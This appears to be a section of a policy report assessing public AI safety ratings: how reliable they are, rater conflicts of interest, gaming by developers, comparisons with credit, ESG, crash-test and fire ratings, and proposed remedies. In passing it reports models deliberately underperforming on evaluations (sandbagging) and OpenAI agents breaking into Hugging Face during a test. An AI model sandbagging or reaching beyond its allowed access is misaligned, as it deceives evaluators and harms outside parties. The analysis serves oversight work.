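All four schemes focus on developers and their models, but most organisations that use AI are deployers. AIQA Global, a Chicago company, launched a rating for deployers in April 2026. *A Scoring System for AI Governance and Accountability* (Shashoua, 2026) describes the company's AIQ score, which runs from 0 to 200 and uses 250 data points, 50 for each of five areas: strategy; oversight and accountability; technical robustness; responsible AI and compliance; and adaptability and education.

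The organisation being rated appears to pay for the rating. AIQA calls the organisations it assesses clients, and AIQA Global (2026) announced that the law firm Vedder had selected it to assess the firm's own use of AI. The announcement does not include a fee or a score. AIQA also hopes to use public disclosures to produce "shadow" ratings of every publicly traded company, which would not need the companies' consent.

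AIQA, which sells the score, says that its method is transparent and reproducible and the score independent. No outside study supports these claims. The score is modelled on an IQ test, with an average of 100, but an IQ test gets its average from a large sample of people. Vedder was AIQA's first law firm, so it is unclear which firms would supply the average for that industry. Even with a good sample, a score of 120 would show only that a firm was better governed than its peers, not that its AI was safe.

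The score also measures preparation more than results. Chase Malackowski, who developed the method, told Shashoua that it is meant to grade how well a company is placed to adopt AI as the technology changes. The tax company could score well for training its staff and documenting its oversight even if its chatbot kept making up deductions. AIQA presents the score as useful to insurers, but in its disclaimer it gives no assurance about "risk outcomes, or insurance eligibility".

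## Whether public ratings are reliable and change behaviour

A rating can be useless because the grade has little to do with the risk or because nobody acts on the grade, and either problem can occur without the other. Investors relied heavily on credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, though many were badly wrong. An accurate grade for a chatbot does nothing for safety if customers choose on price and the developer ignores the grade.

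### Raters disagree about the same companies

Stelling and colleagues gave Meta's safety framework 21% and Google DeepMind's 20%. AI Lab Watch, a website where the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman scored AI companies, also gave Google DeepMind 20% but gave Meta only 5%. Stelling and colleagues counted only written commitments, and Meta's framework is more explicit than Google DeepMind's about threat scenarios and monitoring after release. Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other raters also count safety research and model cards. Both of Meta's scores could therefore be fair, but a customer who saw only one might take it for a rating of the whole company.

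The Future of Life Institute and Emmerson and colleagues rate the same nine companies, which allows a fuller comparison.

| Company | AI Safety Index (out of 4.3) | Place | Systemic Risk Index (out of 100) | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 73.5 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | 67.5 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 3 | 50.9 | 5 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | 33.9 | 7 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 5 | 59.3 | 4 |
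| Alibaba | 0.87 | 6 | 48.3 | 6 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 7 | 59.6 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 8 | 31.6 | 8 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 9 | 17.9 | 9 |

The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.70. The agreement comes from the top two and bottom two companies, which are the same in both ratings. Among the five in between, xAI scores lowest in the institute's rating and highest in the Systemic Risk Index. The institute's experts marked xAI down for its governance and conduct, whereas the index only tests how models respond.

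Ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance have the same problem, and economists have studied it on a much larger scale. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, averaging 0.54. For credit ratings, the correlation is 0.99. To explain the disagreement, they sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, estimated how each agency combined them, and worked out how much each kind of difference contributed to it.

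| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by lawsuits | 56% |
| Scope | One agency counts lobbying, another leaves it out | 38% |
| Weights | Both count lobbying and labour practices, but one gives labour more weight | 6% |

Persuading the agencies to adopt the same weights would therefore have achieved little. Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect": an agency that scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in the others. The effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after allowing for the company and the category. The institute's reviewers could have the same tendency when they grade one company in several domains, but their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't check.

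Nobody has divided up the disagreement between AI ratings in this way, and the shares could be quite different. But measurement clearly matters in AI too. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) took five benchmarks whose categories of harm all come from AI companies' usage policies. They paired each benchmark's questions with each benchmark's scoring method and tested all 25 combinations on 13 open models. Every scoring method was applied to the same set of answers, so any difference between methods came from the scoring alone.

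One benchmark's own scoring method marked 97% of the answers to its questions as unsafe, while another method marked only about 12% of the same answers as unsafe. Changing the scoring method generally altered the results more than changing the questions, but this held for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the finding suggestive. The ranking was stable at the extremes. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, while a model adapted for finance moved across nine places. Buyers rarely need a benchmark to rule out the worst model. A rating would be most useful for choosing between mid-ranked models, whose places are the least certain.

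### Nobody has tested an AI rating against later incidents

Raters could all agree and still be wrong, so a better test of a rating is whether the companies or systems with poor grades go on to cause more harm. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) ran this test on its car ratings and reported in 2011 that drivers of cars with its top rating for side crashes were 70% less likely to die in a driver's-side crash than drivers of cars with its lowest rating. No published study has tested whether any AI rating predicts later incidents.

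Researchers may now have the data for a first test of whether grades predict incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) describes a collection of 9,001 AI incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, built from three public databases and coded for which organisation provided or deployed the system. Researchers could take the grades published on a given date and count each company's incidents over the following year. They would need to adjust for the number of users, since a developer with a billion users and 50 incidents has a tenth of the incident rate of one with ten million users and 5 incidents. Press coverage could also skew the counts, because famous companies get more of it. With only nine companies, even a rank correlation of 0.6 between grades and incident rates could easily arise by chance.

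A single case can't establish whether public ratings are reliable. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its broad range of tests. That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of the company's own tests. The incident casts doubt on the rating, but a company that tests more may also discover and disclose more accidents.

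There are good reasons to doubt that test scores alone would predict harm well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance does not reliably predict behaviour in the real world. It cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that raw scores ignore how often people make each kind of request. If a model fails on 1% of both weapons questions and medical questions, and users ask 1,000 of the former and 10 million of the latter, it will give 10 bad answers about weapons and 100,000 about medicine. (The 10 could still be worse.)

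*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that evaluations fall short by a factor of about 1,000 for rare harms. It argues that they still have value because they can establish more modest claims. A rater could therefore reasonably report that a model refuses most requests of a common kind, but not that it will never help with a rare and catastrophic one.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) is the closest thing to a predictive test, though it covers a pre-release method rather than a public rating. The method is meant to forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5-series models will misbehave in use. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments, and made their GPT-5.4 predictions without seeing the outcome. Raters could do the same by publishing an expected failure rate with each grade and checking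 it later. They would usually lack the private conversations, although the researchers also tried the method with public datasets.

### When the rated company pays

Credit rating agencies mostly earn their money from the companies whose bonds they rate. A company that expects a poor grade can hire another agency. According to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's gave its top grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, and 83% of those given the top grade in 2006 were later downgraded. The agencies had also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall, so the downgrades don't show how much the payments influenced the original grades.

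An older episode better isolates the effect of who pays for ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while S&P charged investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in a 2012 paper. They found that Moody's gave higher ratings while it alone charged issuers, and that the difference disappeared once S&P charged them too. Agencies with the same incentives can make the same mistakes, so the near-perfect correlation between their credit ratings is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. ESG rating agencies, which investors pay, disagree far more.

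One AI rater, AIQA Global, appears to charge the organisations it assesses. A rater can also have a conflict of interest without being paid for the grade. SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues worked, helped write G42's safety framework, then ranked it third of twelve. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons, so readers can check whether the ranking was generous.

The best evidence on how to reduce such conflicts comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The law required certain plants to hire an auditor to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran a two-year trial with the state regulator on 473 plants. About half kept the existing system. For the rest, the trial changed the auditors' position in several ways:

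- the auditor's assignment to a plant was random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee;
- independent engineers repeated some of the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot. Independent measurements found that 59% did. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. It also reduced plants' emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

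This evidence is unusually strong because plants were randomly assigned to the new system. But the trial tested four changes together, so it can't show which of them mattered most. The regulator could also punish plants for breaking the limits, up to closing them, so an accurate report could lead to penalties. If customers and regulators ignored AI ratings, the same reform might make the ratings more accurate without making any system safer. Particulate emissions are also much easier to re-measure than a chatbot's safety.

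### Learning the test, changing the model and choosing the evidence

Companies can improve the part of a product that a rater examines and neglect the rest. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) introduced a crash test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Only 3 of the first 11 cars got one of the top two ratings, and carmakers then strengthened their designs. In 2016 the institute repeated the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had the top rating on the driver's side. Only one protected the passenger well enough for the same rating. Favouring the driver makes some sense, since a car may carry no passenger, but passengers had good reason to feel misled. The institute began publishing passenger-side ratings in 2017.

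AI developers can cheaply raise a model's rating by training it on questions that resemble a benchmark. Some models may also behave differently when tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models deliberately did worse on an evaluation than elsewhere. This could hide a dangerous ability from a rater.

A rating can also go out of date when the model changes. Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the same 100 sensitive questions in March and June 2023. It answered 21% of them directly in March and 5% in June, though its name had not changed. The model had become more cautious, but a change in either direction would have misled a customer relying on the March result.

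Companies also influence which evidence a rater sees. In April 2025 Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, to LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. That version came second, but when LMArena later ranked the version Meta had released to the public, it came 32nd. LMArena measures popularity, not safety, but a safety rater that lets developers choose which version it tests could also rate a different version from the one the public uses.

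More often, developers don't disclose information. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Companies rarely reveal how much they invest in protecting their models from theft, so the Future of Life Institute looks instead at how they evaluate the cybersecurity risks of the models themselves. This is a sensible substitute, but it doesn't measure investment in preventing theft.

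### Car safety ratings

The lopsided SUVs suggest that ratings influence how carmakers build cars, but also that carmakers game them. US regulators had no equivalent test, so the rating was the most plausible reason to strengthen just one front corner. The institute has several advantages over AI raters. The insurers that fund it save money when fewer people get hurt. It can buy cars from dealers, so carmakers can't refuse to take part. It also tests the same model that customers drive, at least until the next redesign.

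Roof strength is a less clear case. In 2009 the institute began to measure how much force a car's roof could withstand before it crumpled by five inches. The top rating required four times the car's weight. Roofs became stronger, and the risk of serious injury in a rollover fell by 27%. The ratings can't be credited with all of this improvement, because in the same year the government decided to double its minimum for most cars, from one and a half times the car's weight to three times. The top rating still gave carmakers a reason to exceed the legal minimum.

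In March 2024 the institute published its first grades for partly automated driving systems, which steer and control speed but need an attentive driver. It graded each system's safeguards against misuse by checking whether the car detects that the driver is looking away, how quickly it warns them, and what it does if they don't respond. Of 14 systems, 11 got the lowest grade, including Tesla's Autopilot, and none got the highest. These grades are a good model for AI agents that depend on human oversight, because they measure whether the product keeps the person involved. They don't measure how well the car drives, and a low grade doesn't force the maker to change anything.

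### Fire-protection scores feed into premiums

Unlike crash ratings, which car buyers have to look up and care about, fire-protection scores affect people who have never heard of them, because many insurers use the scores to set premiums for buildings in the area. The Insurance Services Office, which also wrote the standard AI exclusions, grades the fire protection of US communities from 1 (best) to 10. The fire department accounts for 50 of a possible 105.5 points, and the water supply for 40.

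If a better score would save each of 10,000 households $40 a year, the combined saving of $400,000 a year gives the town council a good argument for buying a fire engine. This works even if no household understands the scoring and nobody is ashamed of a bad grade. The link between scores and savings is imperfect because insurers use the scores in different ways, and some don't use them at all.

Trout and colleagues recommend a similar rating schedule for AI agents, along with a research body modelled on the IIHS. The idea is attractive because underwriters would have a financial reason to read the ratings. But an agent can get new tools overnight, so its rating could become outdated much faster than one based on hydrants. Insurers would also need claims data to confirm that better scores go with smaller losses, since otherwise the discount would reward paperwork rather than lower risk.

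### Who has acted on an AI rating

There is no public record of a buyer rejecting an AI system, a regulator opening an investigation or an insurer changing a premium because of any of the public AI ratings described so far. Some may have done so privately. The closest example is ElevenLabs' insurance, but it is based on a certificate that the company sought for its own product, not on a grade that lets customers compare rival products.

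Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be liable for up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework, which is among the documents that raters assess. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law could make a good score more meaningful, since a company that breaks a firm promise might have to pay a penalty. It could also discourage firm promises, because vaguer wording lowers a developer's score but also reduces its legal risk.

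The rated companies have at least responded to raters' questions. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies had taken part in the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time. Five answered again in 2026, though xAI did not. But filling in a survey takes little effort, and the scores show little lasting improvement. The seven companies in all three of the latest editions averaged 1.40 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), 1.64 that winter and 1.47 in summer 2026. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02, then fell to 0.47. The institute changed some indicators and reviewers between editions, so part of this movement may be unrelated to what the companies did.

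Some companies have regressed on safety commitments while being rated. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the institute's finding that the largest developers have weakened key commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Anthropic still kept first place in the ratings. xAI included specific thresholds in a draft of its framework but removed them from the final version. According to Stelling and colleagues, its Grok 4 model exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests.

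The ratings may still have had an effect, because the companies might have retreated further without them. Stelling and colleagues also show that ratings have room to help, since a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. But competitors currently influence these companies more than a C+ rating does.

### Remedies

Random assignment would suit ratings and certificates that companies pay for. In a scheme like Connecticut's pilot, the state could collect the fees and choose each developer's certifier at random. This would remove the incentive to please a client, though with at most five certifiers, developers would still be assigned the same ones again. Random assignment would do little to improve ratings from the Future of Life Institute, which companies don't hire, or from a rater whose staff hope to work for a developer one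 day.

Surprise retests address both gaming and later changes to a model. If a rater retests a random 20% of systems each quarter, a system that has become worse has a 41% chance (0.8^4) of going a whole year without a retest. With only nine companies to rate, the rater could retest them all. It should use an ordinary customer's account, as the IIHS buys cars from ordinary dealers, because a developer that recognised the rater could supply a safer version than customers get.

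It would take less work to let a grade expire after six months or when the developer releases a major update, whichever comes first. A developer could then get rid of a bad grade by releasing a major update, so the old grade should stay visible, marked as out of date, until the rater has assessed the new version.

Publishing the method helps outsiders see why ratings disagree. The study of ESG ratings was only possible because the agencies shared their indicators with the researchers. An AI rater can keep its test questions secret and still publish its scoring rules, the version of the system it tested and a sample of marked answers. Given what Khan and Hadfield-Menell found, the scoring rules are the most important of these. Publication would not make raters agree, and perhaps they shouldn't, since a hospital and a defence ministry have different concerns.

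A right of reply lets a company correct mistakes before they spread. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has proposed requiring ESG raters to notify a company before first publishing its rating, let it correct factual errors, and give it the data behind the rating on request, according to ESG Today's *FCA Releases New Proposed Rules to Regulate ESG Ratings Providers*. A well-staffed AI developer could use this stage to argue for a higher grade. Limiting replies to factual corrections, and publishing them along with any change to the grade, would reduce that risk.

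Britain is also introducing supervision of ESG raters. The FCA published its final rules on 3 November 2026, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA brings ESG ratings providers under scope for first time* (2026). Under the FCA's *PS26/22*, raters can apply for authorisation from 24 June 2027 and will need it from 29 June 2028, unless an exclusion applies. The FCA had found that 55% of ESG ratings users worried about how raters build the ratings, and 48% about how transparent they are. Its 2025 proposals covered transparency, governance, conflicts of interest, and the handling of complaints and other feedback.

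These demands are sensible, and an AI rater could adopt most of them voluntarily. They should make conflicts of interest like those in credit rating easier to spot. But the four areas did not include a common way of measuring performance, and differences in measurement caused more than half of the disagreement between ESG agencies. Two supervised raters could therefore follow every rule and still give the same company very different grades. The British rules also cover only ESG ratings, so a firm that rated only AI safety would probably not need authorisation.
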